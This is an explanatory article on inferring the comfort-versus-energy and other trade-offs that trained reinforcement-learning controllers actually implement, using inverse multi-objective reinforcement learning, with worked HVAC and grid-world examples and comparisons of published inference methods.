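# Inferring the trade-off a learned policy actually implements from its behaviour

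## Configured weights, learned policies and the trade-offs they produce

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many of its applications have conflicting objectives. For example, a heating system should keep occupants comfortable but use little energy, and a traffic signal should keep queues short without making the junction dangerous. Operators usually settle the conflict by giving each objective a numerical weight and training the controller on the weighted sum.

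The weights record what the operators wanted. The trained controller is normally a neural network, so an auditor can't read from it directly how much discomfort it accepts per kilowatt-hour saved. The auditor has to watch what the controller does, or test it in chosen situations, and infer the weights that would explain its choices. The central idea is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

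### An office with two objectives

*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) describes a typical case of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), run in a building simulator. The building is a single-storey office of 464 square metres with five zones. Every 15 minutes the controller reads 20 variables, among them the hour, the weather, the indoor temperature, the number of occupants and the current power draw. It then sets two temperatures, one below which the heating comes on and one above which the cooling does. A simulated year holds 35,040 such decisions. The reward at each step is a penalty in two parts:

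reward = −ω · λ_P · (power in watts) − (1 − ω) · λ_C · (degrees outside the comfort range)

Here ω is the configured weight on power, 1 − ω is the weight on comfort, and λ_P and λ_C are constants that scale watts and degrees to a comparable size.

Suppose that energy prices rise and the building's manager moves ω from 0.5 to 0.7. If the engineers trained the controller for one fixed set of weights, they have to train it again. Some newer controllers take the weights as an input alongside the sensor readings, so an operator can change them without retraining. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019) proposed a network of this kind in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for priorities that shift during operation. Either way, the bills go down a little and a few people complain of the cold. The manager would like to know how much comfort the controller now gives up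 for each unit of energy saved, and whether that matches the new setting.

### The terms

The *state* s is everything about the present that affects what happens next, and the *action* a is what the controller sets. The *policy* π is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s. Real sensors measure only part of the state. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that they only partly capture the heat stored in a building's envelope and water pipes, so engineers add past measurements and forecasts to the controller's inputs.

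A policy that saves energy at night by letting the building cool may pay for it in the morning. Training therefore aims at the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with 0 ≤ γ < 1

The discount factor γ is also part of the trade-off. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), a large set of simulated buildings for testing such controllers, uses γ = 0.98 with a five-minute step. A reward just under three hours away then counts half as much as an immediate one, which limits how far in advance preheating can be worthwhile.

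To keep comfort and energy apart, replace the single reward with a *vector reward*, one number per objective. The *return vector* is then the policy's expected discounted return on each objective, listed together:

v(π) = (v_comfort(π), v_energy(π))

The expectation averages over weather, occupancy and any randomness in the policy, so a policy's return vector depends on the climate.

*Linear scalarisation* turns the vector back into one number by multiplying each entry by its weight and adding:

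w·v = w_comfort · v_comfort + w_energy · v_energy

Training on the weighted reward at every step amounts to searching for the policy with the largest w·v(π), because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, so by convention the weights add up to one. With two objectives, choosing one weight therefore determines the other.

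One return vector *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of attainable return vectors that no other attainable vector dominates. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, illustrates both with four settings of a traffic signal, scored on delay (minutes per vehicle, as a negative number) and safety (0 to 10): (−10, 9), (−8, 7), (−12, 7) and (−9, 7.5). The setting (−8, 7) dominates (−12, 7) because it has a shorter delay and the same safety score. The other three settings form the front. Going from (−10, 9) to (−8, 7) reduces delay by two minutes and safety by two points, an *exchange rate* of one point per minute.

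### Three things that are easy to confuse

The *configured weights* are numbers in a settings file. The *return vector* is what the policy achieves, in degrees and kilowatt-hours. The *revealed weights* are the weights under which the policy's behaviour would be optimal, that is, every w for which

w·v(π) ≥ w·v(π′) for every policy π′ that the building allows

Trained policies are rarely exactly optimal, so an auditor accepts any w for which the shortfall, called the *regret*, is below a small tolerance.

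Configured weights need translating before anyone can compare them with anything. In the office above, one watt costs the controller as much reward as

(ω · λ_P) / ((1 − ω) · λ_C)

degrees outside the comfort range. At ω = 0.5 the weights cancel and the exchange rate is simply λ_P/λ_C. The 2024 study describes this setting as a complete balance between comfort and power, on the assumption that the scaling factors are right, but the balance sits entirely in those two constants. The manager's move from 0.5 to 0.7 looks modest and multiplies the price of a watt by 2.3. There is a more basic trap too: in the study's general formula ω multiplies comfort, while in the reward it trains with ω multiplies power. Someone who took the convention from the wrong equation would turn the dial the wrong way.

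Other differences in formula also distort comparisons. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) sums the comfort penalty over eight zones, whereas Taboga and colleagues average it over zones. With the other constants equal, a degree of discomfort in every zone of an eight-zone house weighs eight times as much under the sum as under the average.

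Of these, Taboga and colleagues try most carefully to give a weight a fixed meaning. They divide energy use by the average consumption of a conventional controller in the same type of building and climate, and interpret the energy weight as the temperature deviation that one unit of this normalised energy is worth. The exchange rate still varies, because their comfort penalty is the square of the deviation. With an energy weight of 0.5, one unit of energy is worth a 0.71 °C deviation in every zone if the zones start on target, but only about 0.12 °C of further deviation if they are already 2 °C off.

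Configured weights also do not determine the return vector. Taboga and colleagues trained policies with energy weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 in two types of office. Energy use fell as the weight rose. Temperatures hardly changed in the medium office, but in the small office the policy switched the HVAC system off at high weights. They call that policy degenerate and conclude that the same weights may not produce the same trade-off in different buildings.

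It is less clear that anything went wrong in training. At a weight of 5, a controller that uses no energy outscores the conventional one as long as the mean squared deviation rises by less than 5. For a building otherwise exactly on target, that means a root-mean-square deviation of up to about 2.2 °C. Shutting down may have been the best available policy for that weight, in which case the revealed weights agree with the configured ones and the operator chose a bad weight. Or training may have missed a policy that kept the office tolerable with very little energy. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what other combinations of energy use and temperature deviation were achievable in the small office.

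In general, too, a return vector alone does not determine the revealed weights. In an invented example, the controllers of two buildings each let the temperature stray by 4 degree-hours a day (a degree-hour is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour) and use 100 kWh a day, but the alternatives available to them differ.

| | Policy in use | More comfortable alternative | Thriftier alternative | Rates at which the policy in use is best |
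|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building A | 4 degree-hours, 100 kWh | 2 degree-hours, 110 kWh | 10 degree-hours, 90 kWh | 1.7 to 5 kWh per degree-hour |
| Building B | 4 degree-hours, 100 kWh | 2 degree-hours, 140 kWh | 10 degree-hours, 60 kWh | 6.7 to 20 kWh per degree-hour |

In building A, the controller could have removed 2 degree-hours for 10 kWh and did not, which implies that it values a degree-hour at no more than 5 kWh. It also could have saved 10 kWh by accepting 6 more degree-hours and did not, which implies a value of at least 1.7 kWh. The same arithmetic for building B gives a range that does not overlap with A's. The revealed weights correspond to the slope of the Pareto front at the policy's position, which cannot be determined from that single point. If building A also allowed 3 degree-hours for 95 kWh, the policy in use would be worse on both measures, and no positive weights could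 explain it.

Even an auditor who knows every alternative policy can only infer a range of weights, because different weights can share the same optimal policy. In a simulated mining task built by Abels and colleagues, where the agent mines two ores to sell and tries to save fuel, all possible weights fall into seven regions, each with one optimal policy. Even when an agent takes the weights as an input, changing them may not change its behaviour. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can ignore its weight input and still score well on the field's standard measures.

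### What an auditor has to work with

Logs are the easiest material to obtain. They record what the controller observed and what it did in response, usually alongside meter readings, and an auditor who knows the objectives can use them to estimate what the policy achieved. They cover only the situations that arose and the policies that were run. They also record the behaviour of the whole installation, not just the policy. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes an air-handling controller whose reward contains only temperature, while separate logic overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. Some of the ventilation in that building's logs therefore comes from the override, and an auditor who did not know about it would look for a reward weight to explain that ventilation.

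An auditor may instead be allowed to query the policy. The auditor submits a real or made-up situation and sees the action the policy chooses or, better, the probabilities of all the actions. The auditor can then change one thing at a time, such as the outdoor temperature or the weight input if there is one. Queries don't show what an action would lead to.

With a simulator, the auditor can estimate a policy's consequences over many years of weather, run other policies for comparison, and train new ones for chosen weights. These results fill in the missing columns of the table above. A simulator usually exists already for buildings, because trial and error in an occupied office is expensive and engineers train these controllers on a model first. However, the operator or vendor may not share it, and it may not match the building well.

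In any of these cases, the auditor may or may not know the objectives. Knowing them means being able to compute each objective's reward from the data, which requires details such as the comfort range, the shape of the penalty and which meter is used. The auditor may lack this knowledge because a vendor keeps the comfort formula secret, or because the reward includes a term for compressor wear that nobody mentioned.

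The audit should return a set of weights or an exchange rate, with its uncertainty. For building A, a usable result might be "between 1.7 and 5 kWh per degree-hour, on last winter's weather, assuming the policy is within two per cent of optimal". The units, conditions and tolerance are all part of the result. A weight given only as "0.6 on comfort" means little without the scaling constants.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

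Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a policy, or a record of its actions, and infers a reward function that would account for them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and produces a policy. If the policy chooses well, the expected return after the action it picked must be at least as high as after any other available action. The auditor collects many such inequalities and looks for a reward function that satisfies them. The assumption that links reward to choice, here that the policy chooses well, is called the *behavioural model*. A softer version assumes only that the policy is more likely to pick better actions than worse ones.

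Without further restrictions, the unknown reward function has a separate value for every combination of state and action. Even a very coarse model of the office, with 10 indoor temperatures, 10 outdoor temperatures, 24 hours and 10 possible settings, has 24,000 unknown values. Many reward functions will fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

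Knowing the objectives shrinks the problem. The reward must then have the form w·r(s, a), where the auditor can compute r and only w is missing. Each inequality becomes

w·(v(π) − v(π′)) ≥ 0

which is linear in the weights, so every alternative policy π′ either leaves the range of possible weights alone or cuts a piece off it. The bounds for the two buildings came about in just this way. With d objectives there are d − 1 numbers to find, and for comfort against energy there is one.

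*Inverse multi-objective reinforcement learning* is IRL with several objectives. The auditor may know the objectives and want only their weights, or may have to infer some of the objectives too, which is harder. Estimating only the weights requires a complete list of objectives. If the reward includes compressor wear but the auditor's list doesn't, its influence will show up in the estimated weights on comfort and energy.

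## What behaviour can and cannot determine about the weights

Together, the revealed weights of a policy π form its *revealed set*, W(π):

W(π) = { w : w·(v(π) − v(π′)) ≥ 0 for every attainable policy π′ }

All weights are non-negative. If the auditor knows the objectives and assumes only that the policy is optimal, the policy's overall results in one building can narrow the weights to the set W(π) but no further. Longer logs give a better estimate of v(π), but they don't shrink W(π).

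### A worked example

An invented heating system can run three policies. Higher scores are better for both comfort and energy saving.

| Policy | Comfort | Energy saving | Weights on comfort for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2/3 to 1 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4/11 to 2/3 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 to 4/11 |

Suppose the auditor finds the system running B, and let w be the weight on comfort. B's weighted return is 7w + 6(1 − w). This is at least as high as A's return, 10w, when 6(1 − w) ≥ 3w, or w ≤ 2/3. It is at least as high as C's, 10(1 − w), when 7w ≥ 4(1 − w), or w ≥ 4/11. The revealed set therefore runs from about 0.36 to 0.67. The exchange rate is w divided by 1 − w, so it lies between about 0.57 and 2 units of saving per unit of comfort.

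If the operators configured a weight of 0.6, the auditor has found no discrepancy. That doesn't confirm 0.6, since a weight of 0.4 would have led to the same policy. If they configured 0.75, A scores 7.5 and B scores 6.75, so a system that chooses B is not making the trade-off the operators asked for.

Allowing for imperfect training widens the range. With a regret tolerance of 0.5, B's weights run from 0.32 to 0.72, or from 0.47 to 2.6 units of saving per unit of comfort.

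### Policies that no weights explain

A fourth policy, D, has a return of (3, 7.5). None of the other three dominates it, because A and B save less energy and C is less comfortable. D does at least as well as B only if w is at most 3/11 (0.27), and at least as well as C only if w is at least 5/11 (0.45). No weight meets both conditions, so D is not optimal for any weight and its revealed set is empty.

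An operator who requires a comfort score of at least 3 and otherwise wants to save as much energy as possible would still choose D from these four. A rule with a minimum isn't a weighted sum, so no weights can represent it.

However, randomising between B and C beats D on both objectives. If the system tosses a coin at the start of each winter to choose between them, its expected return is (3.5, 8). *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) studies Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of such control problems. It proves more generally that the attainable return vectors form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, and that deterministic policies attain all its corners. D falls short of the line between B and C, so it lies inside the polytope.

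*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that varying the weights reaches every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that, for any given linear weights, some deterministic policy is optimal, so operators who train on a weighted sum lose nothing by staying deterministic. Gaps like D's therefore occur only when policies are restricted, for example by a rule against randomising or by a network too small to represent the better options.

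An empty revealed set means that the policy is beatable or that its designer wanted something other than a weighted sum. A generous tolerance can hide this. D's regret is smallest at w = 4/11, where B and C tie and the regret is 0.5. With a tolerance of exactly 0.5, the auditor would assign D the single weight 4/11, or about 0.36. This estimate would look precise only because the tolerance happens to equal D's minimum regret.

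The coin-tossing policy has a single revealed weight, exactly 4/11, because it is optimal only at the weight that makes B and C equally good. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers any way of combining the objectives, linear or not, in which improving one always helps. With K objectives, the best policy is then a mixture of at most K Pareto-optimal deterministic policies. A mixture of B and C could therefore also come from operators with nonlinear preferences. In that case, 4/11 gives their exchange rate at that point on the front but may be wrong elsewhere.

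### The same behaviour in other units

If the auditor measures energy saving in units a tenth of the size, B's return becomes (7, 60) and C's becomes (0, 100), although the heating system has not changed. The same two inequalities now give a w between 40/47 and 60/63, or about 0.85 to 0.95, instead of 0.36 to 0.67.

An operator's weight of 0.6 in the old units corresponds to 0.94 in the new ones. An auditor who compared the old 0.6 directly with the new interval would report a divergence that doesn't exist. The new interval is also a third as wide, which makes the estimate look more precise. The exchange rate avoids both problems. Its interval changes from 0.57–2 large units of saving per unit of comfort to 5.7–20 small units, and the upper end is 3.5 times the lower end in both cases.

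### How unequal the ranges can be

*Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2023) gives the revealed sets for Convex Deep Sea Treasure, a small problem used to test an inference algorithm. An agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one square at a time, losing one point per step. The episode ends when it reaches one of ten treasures, and the more valuable treasures are further away. Each treasure corresponds to one policy. The front is convex, so no policy is in D's position.

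| Treasure reached | Weight on treasure | Price of one step, in units of treasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00–0.05 | 19 or more |
| 2 | 0.06–0.07 | 13 to 16 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.09 | 10 to 12 |
| 4 | 0.10–0.11 | 8.1 to 9.0 |
| 5 | 0.12–0.14 | 6.1 to 7.3 |
| 6 | 0.15–0.16 | 5.3 to 5.7 |
| 7 | 0.17–0.20 | 4.0 to 4.9 |
| 8 | 0.21–0.33 | 2.0 to 3.8 |
| 9 | 0.34–0.50 | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.51–1.00 | 0 to 0.96 |

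The weights come from Lu and colleagues, to two decimals, and the trade-off ratios follow from them as (1 − w)/w. The tenth policy covers almost half of the scale and the second only about a hundredth. Raising the weight on treasure from 0.55 to 0.95 does not change behaviour, whereas raising it from 0.06 to 0.10 moves the agent from the second treasure to the fourth. An error of 0.04 in an estimated weight may therefore be harmless or serious, so Lu and colleagues count an inferred weight as correct if it falls anywhere in the policy's range.

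The range for the tenth policy is wide because there is no eleventh treasure. An agent that mildly prefers treasure to time behaves just like one that doesn't care about time, since neither can go further for more treasure. The first policy has the same problem at the other end, though this is harder to see from the weights. Its range of 0.00 to 0.05 is narrow, but a step could be worth 19 units of treasure or 19,000 within that range.

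### Terms whose weights leave no trace

A richer set of alternatives would narrow the range in these examples, but some weights remain undetermined however many alternatives there are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same. The best known is *potential-based shaping*, which engineers use to speed up training.

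In a heating system, such a term might pay a small bonus whenever the temperature moves towards its target. To construct it, the engineer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), for example minus the number of degrees from the target. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole run, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

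Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't control. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the special case in which the starting potential averages zero, so shaping leaves every policy's expected return unchanged.

Suppose the operators list this bonus as a third objective, "responsiveness", and give it a weight. Every policy has the same return on it, so its entry in v(π) − v(π′) is always zero, and its weight drops out of every inequality that defines the revealed set. The weight could be 0.01 or 0.9, and the auditor can recover only the ratio of the other two. Queries don't help either, because shaping shifts the long-term value of every action in a state by the same amount.

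The cancellation is exact only if the term contains the right discount factor. An engineer might leave γ out and reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The sum then has an additional part, (1 − γ) times the discounted potentials of the later states. With the γ of 0.98 that Taboga and colleagues use, the bonus acts like a comfort penalty at 2 per cent of the bonus's nominal weight. Behaviour then depends slightly on the responsiveness weight, though this effect would be hard to separate from that of an ordinary comfort objective.

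Linearly dependent objectives have the same defect. If a building pays a flat price p per kilowatt-hour and the operators put one weight on energy and another on cost, the two terms combine into

(w_energy + p · w_cost) · energy

and behaviour depends only on the sum in brackets. Any split between the two weights that keeps the sum constant will do. A tariff that varies by the hour breaks the dependence, because the controller can then save money by using the same energy at another time.

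Objectives can also be dependent in less obvious ways. Skalse and colleagues define a transformation called *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. A penalty of 10 for an event that follows an action one time in ten has the same effect on a controller's choices as a guaranteed penalty of 1 for the action itself. If the operators list both as objectives, nobody can work out their separate weights from behaviour.

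An auditor can test for such problems before collecting any data. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) assume a behavioural model with some randomness in the choices. They prove that behaviour then determines the reward if and only if the only combination of the known objectives that amounts to a shaping term is the one that is zero everywhere. If the objectives are also linearly independent, behaviour determines the weights too. To check these conditions, the auditor needs the formulas for the objectives and a model of how the building responds.

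Hard limits on behaviour hide further information about the weights. In an example from the same paper, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, the second of which is worth 2 more than the first. It would normally pick the second action 88 per cent of the time, but a safety rule caps that at 75 per cent. An auditor who knows about the cap can conclude only that the second action is worth at least 1.1 more than the first, because any larger difference would also produce 75 per cent. An auditor who doesn't know about the cap will wrongly conclude that the difference is 1.1. Similarly, if a ventilation system keeps carbon dioxide exactly at a legal limit to save energy, its behaviour gives a lower bound on the weight of energy but no upper bound.

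### What the behavioural model contributes

So far the auditor has assumed that the policy is optimal. Many IRL methods assume instead that it chooses actions randomly, and that the probability of each action grows exponentially with its long-term value. Actions of nearly equal value are then about equally likely, and bad mistakes are rare. Skalse and colleagues compare what an auditor could learn about a completely unknown reward function under each assumption, given unlimited data.

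| Data | Changes to the reward that no amount of this data can detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy, including every tied action, in all states | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Noisy policy in all states | Potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Logs of a noisy policy | The same, and any change in situations that cannot arise |
| Logs of an optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the policy visits |

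The noisy policy is much more informative because its mistakes show how close the alternatives were. In the heating example, suppose the system picks one of the policies A, B and C at random for each winter, with probabilities that grow exponentially with their weighted returns. The auditor finds that it picks B 69 per cent of the time and A and C 15 per cent each. The weighted returns of A and C, 10w and 10(1 − w), must then be equal, so w = 0.5. If the system always picked B, the auditor could infer only that w lies between 0.36 and 0.67.

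The calculation depends on the assumption about noise. If the system picks A and C for some unrelated reason, such as leftover exploration from training, the calculation still gives a single number, but there is no reason to believe it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) argue in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that without some randomness of the assumed kind, one can infer very little about the underlying reward. Their claim concerns unrestricted reward functions, and when the objectives are known, the revealed set of an optimal policy may still be narrow enough to be useful.

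### Adding a second environment or discount factor

Even with ideal noise and unlimited data, one policy doesn't determine an unrestricted reward. Cao and colleagues prove that an auditor can choose any function u(s) as the long-term value of being in each state, and there will be exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + u(s) − γ · (expected u(s′) after taking a in s)

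The constant λ sets the amount of noise. The last two terms form a shaping term, so all of the remaining freedom in the reward is shaping. In the coarse office model described earlier, the policy gives nine independent probabilities for each of the 2,400 states, or 21,600 in total. That leaves 2,400 of the 24,000 reward values free.

The weights are hard to infer from behaviour because a choice depends on the sum of an action's immediate reward and its future consequences. A controller that heats an empty office at 5 a.m. may be earning reward for warmth at that hour, or preparing for the staff who arrive at 8. Retraining it with a lower discount factor, which makes future rewards count for less, would help distinguish these explanations, since a controller that was only preparing for the staff would do less early heating. Changing how quickly the building loses heat would help in a similar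 way.

Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors or environments, both noisy in the assumed way. A shaping term that leaves one agent's behaviour unchanged will usually change the other's, because the cancellation depends on γ and on how actions lead to new states. They prove that if constants are the only terms that cancel for both agents, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour.

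Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a computer can check this condition by testing whether a matrix built from the two environments has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. On a grid of 100 squares where the agent's moves sometimes go astray, they recovered the reward up to a constant from two agents with different rates of stray moves, and also from two agents that differed only in their discount factors.

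If a building's state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather, the behaviour of any number of agents can't determine the full reward. The controller can't influence the weather, so a bonus for sunny days has no effect on what it does. This matters little to an audit of comfort against energy, because an objective that depends only on the weather wouldn't be part of any trade-off, even though its weight would be undetermined.

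Restricting the form of the reward can help much more. Rolland and colleagues show this with an economic model in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. The model has 400 states, and with an unrestricted reward the matrix has rank 552, below the required 799. If they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), the corresponding matrix has the full rank of 803, and they recover the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. An auditor who knows the objectives but not their weights faces a similar problem.

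Another restriction is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition under which a single policy then determines the reward up to a constant. The assumption fits comfort, which depends on indoor temperature, but not energy use, which depends directly on the controller's action.

Passing the rank test does not guarantee a usable answer. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two environments, each with two states, where the true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In one environment, actions don't affect where the agent goes next. In the other, one action in one state has a slight effect. The rank condition holds however slight that effect is, yet the reward with its sign reversed explains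 both agents' behaviour almost perfectly. A policy trained on the reversed reward does badly in a third environment where actions matter. With finite data, the environments therefore have to differ substantially, and the paper proposes replacing the yes-or-no test with a graded measure of how much they differ.

The auditor also needs the right discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if they are wrong, the true reward may not be among those that reproduce the observed policies.

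When the objectives are known and the policies optimal, a second environment helps in a more elementary way, because the weights must lie in both revealed sets. Suppose the operators use the same weights in another building, where the policies on offer are A′ (10, 0), B′ (8, 3) and C′ (0, 10). The first building gave a range of 0.36 to 0.67 for the weight on comfort. The choice in the new building splits that range into three:

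| Policy in the new building | Weight on comfort, from both buildings | Units of saving per unit of comfort |
|---|---|---|
| C′ | 0.36 to 0.47 | 0.57 to 0.88 |
| B′ | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.88 to 1.5 |
| A′ | 0.60 to 0.67 | 1.5 to 2 |

The width of a revealed set matters for some predictions and not others. In the example, every weight from 0.36 to 0.67 predicts policy B in the first building, so an auditor interested only in that building does not need to narrow the range. Predicting behaviour in the new building requires the narrower range.

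All of this assumes that the agent is optimal in each environment, but a trained network is usually fixed. If engineers move a heating controller to a leakier building and its sensors don't register the difference, it will follow the policy it learned in the old one. An auditor who treated that policy as optimal for the new building would infer the wrong weights. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single agent in an environment that changes over time, provided that the agent adapts. For a heating controller, the changes must appear in its inputs and have been part of its training, such as the seasons or an hourly tariff. An auditor with query access can create such variations. Training a second controller with another discount factor is less satisfactory, because the two networks may have learned different trade-offs from the same reward, and the audit concerns only one of them.

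## Finding the weights that explain a policy's overall results

Finding a revealed set requires comparing the observed policy with every other policy the building allows, and an auditor rarely has that list. But an auditor with a simulator and the formulas for the objectives can train a policy for any chosen weights and measure its returns. The auditor can then use these results to infer the weights from a return vector.

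### Matching returns by trial and error

The auditor guesses weights w, trains a policy π_w for them in the simulator, and compares its return vector with the observed one, changing the guess and retraining until the two match. The observed policy then has the same return under w as the best policy for w, so w belongs to the revealed set. The comparison needs only totals, such as degree-hours and kilowatt-hours over a winter, and no record of individual actions.

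The published methods differ mainly in how they choose the next guess at the weights. *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Ikenaga and Arai, 2024) infers the weight of each objective from a sequence of decisions. Ikenaga and Arai's 2018 paper on the problem used the *projection method*, a technique from apprenticeship learning, in which a program learns a task by imitating an expert. Abbeel and Ng introduced the standard form of the method in 2004. It sets the next weights along the direction from the nearest mixture of the returns reached so far to the observed returns.

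In the worked example, the heating system's policies A, B and C score (10, 0), (7, 6) and (0, 10) on comfort and saving. Suppose the auditor observes B, and the first training run produces A. The direction from A to B is (−3, 6), and the best policy in that direction is C. Neither A nor C matches B, so the next step is to find the point closest to B on the line between them, which is (5.5, 4.5). The direction from there to B is (1.5, 1.5), which gives equal weights. Training with these weights produces B, so the search stops at a weight of 0.5 on comfort, within the correct range of 0.36 to 0.67. If the auditor had started at 0.6, the first run would have produced B and the reported weight would have been 0.6.

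Lu and colleagues, who reimplemented the 2018 method as a baseline, describe its guesses as random samples from the possible weights. Their version may therefore lack the projection step, so its results are weaker evidence about the standard method.

Takayama and Arai (2022), in *Multi-objective deep inverse reinforcement learning for weight estimation of objectives*, use the gap in returns to adjust each weight separately:

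new w_n = w_n · (1 + √(2 log k / N))^(−(v_n(π_w) − v_n(π)))

Here k is the number of objectives, N is the planned number of rounds, and v_n is the return on objective n. If the trained policy is more comfortable than the observed one, the exponent is negative and the comfort weight shrinks; if it is less comfortable, the weight grows.

In the heating example with N = 100, the auditor first guesses a comfort weight of 0.9. Training produces A, which has 3 points more comfort than B and 6 points less saving. The formula multiplies the comfort weight by 0.72 and the saving weight by 1.95. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives a comfort weight of 0.77. A is still the best policy for that weight, so the auditor applies the same factors again and gets 0.55, for which training produces B.

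Both methods take a lot of computation because every guess requires a complete training run. More objectives usually mean more guesses, and the auditor has to repeat the whole search for each controller. Training is also unreliable, so if π_w fails to match the observed returns, the guess may still be right, because the run may have missed the best policy.

### Learning the map from returns to weights

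Lu and colleagues avoid the repeated training. Their method, *dynamic weight-based preference inference* (DWPI), trains one agent for many weights and then fits a second model that runs the relation in reverse:

1. Train an agent that accepts weights as an input, drawing new weights at the start of each episode. For very small problems, train a separate table of action values for each weight instead.
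2. Run the agent with many different weights and record the total reward on each objective.
3. Add noise to some of the records, so that the second model also sees imperfect behaviour.
4. Fit a neural network that takes the total rewards and predicts the weights, minimising the squared error.
5. Average the returns of the policy under audit and feed them to this network.

The last step takes less than a second, and the auditor can repeat it for any number of policies in the same environment. Lu and colleagues report that even a single inference, with all the training included, took 71 to 77 per cent less time than the two baselines on Deep Sea Treasure, but only about 16 per cent less on their traffic problem.

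Many weights lead to the same returns, so the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the training weights that led to those returns. For policy B, with training weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, the network would predict about 0.52 whether the operators had configured 0.4 or 0.6. In Deep Sea Treasure, the estimates for the ninth and tenth treasures, 0.42 and 0.75, are likewise close to the middle of the ranges of weights that lead to those treasures. An estimate's position within its range depends on how the auditor sampled the training weights, so an audit should report the range.

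In a longer version from 2024, Lu and colleagues base a proof of correctness on the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. However, the relation from returns to weights isn't a function until someone picks one weight from each range. The proof shows that a network can represent such a choice, but not that the chosen weight is the one the operators used.

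The network also produces a plausible set of weights even when given the returns of a policy that no weights explain. The auditor can check for this by running the trained agent with the inferred weights and comparing its returns with the policy's, as in ordinary matching.

### How well the method has done in tests

The first test used Deep Sea Treasure and scored the inferred weights against the known weight ranges for its ten policies. In this test, "sub-optimal" demonstrations took one or two unnecessary steps on the way to the treasure.

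| Method | Correct, optimal demonstrations | Correct, one or two extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| DWPI | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Projection method | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Multiplicative weights | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lu and colleagues report 80 per cent for the last entry, but three of the ten values they list are outside the correct ranges. Most of the baselines' errors are on treasures with narrow ranges. For example, on an optimal demonstration of the sixth treasure, the multiplicative method estimated 0.29, but the correct range is 0.15 to 0.16.

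The second test was harder. In Traffic, an agent collects two items near a road with moving cars, and five objectives count: time, items, traffic rules, collisions and bumping into walls. The front is unknown, so Lu and colleagues compare the inferred weights directly with the true ones in four scenarios. One scenario is "Always Safe", in which the agent takes a long detour to stay off the road. The results for optimal demonstrations were:

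| Weights | Time | Items | Traffic rules | Collisions | Walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| DWPI | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Projection method | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multiplicative weights | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

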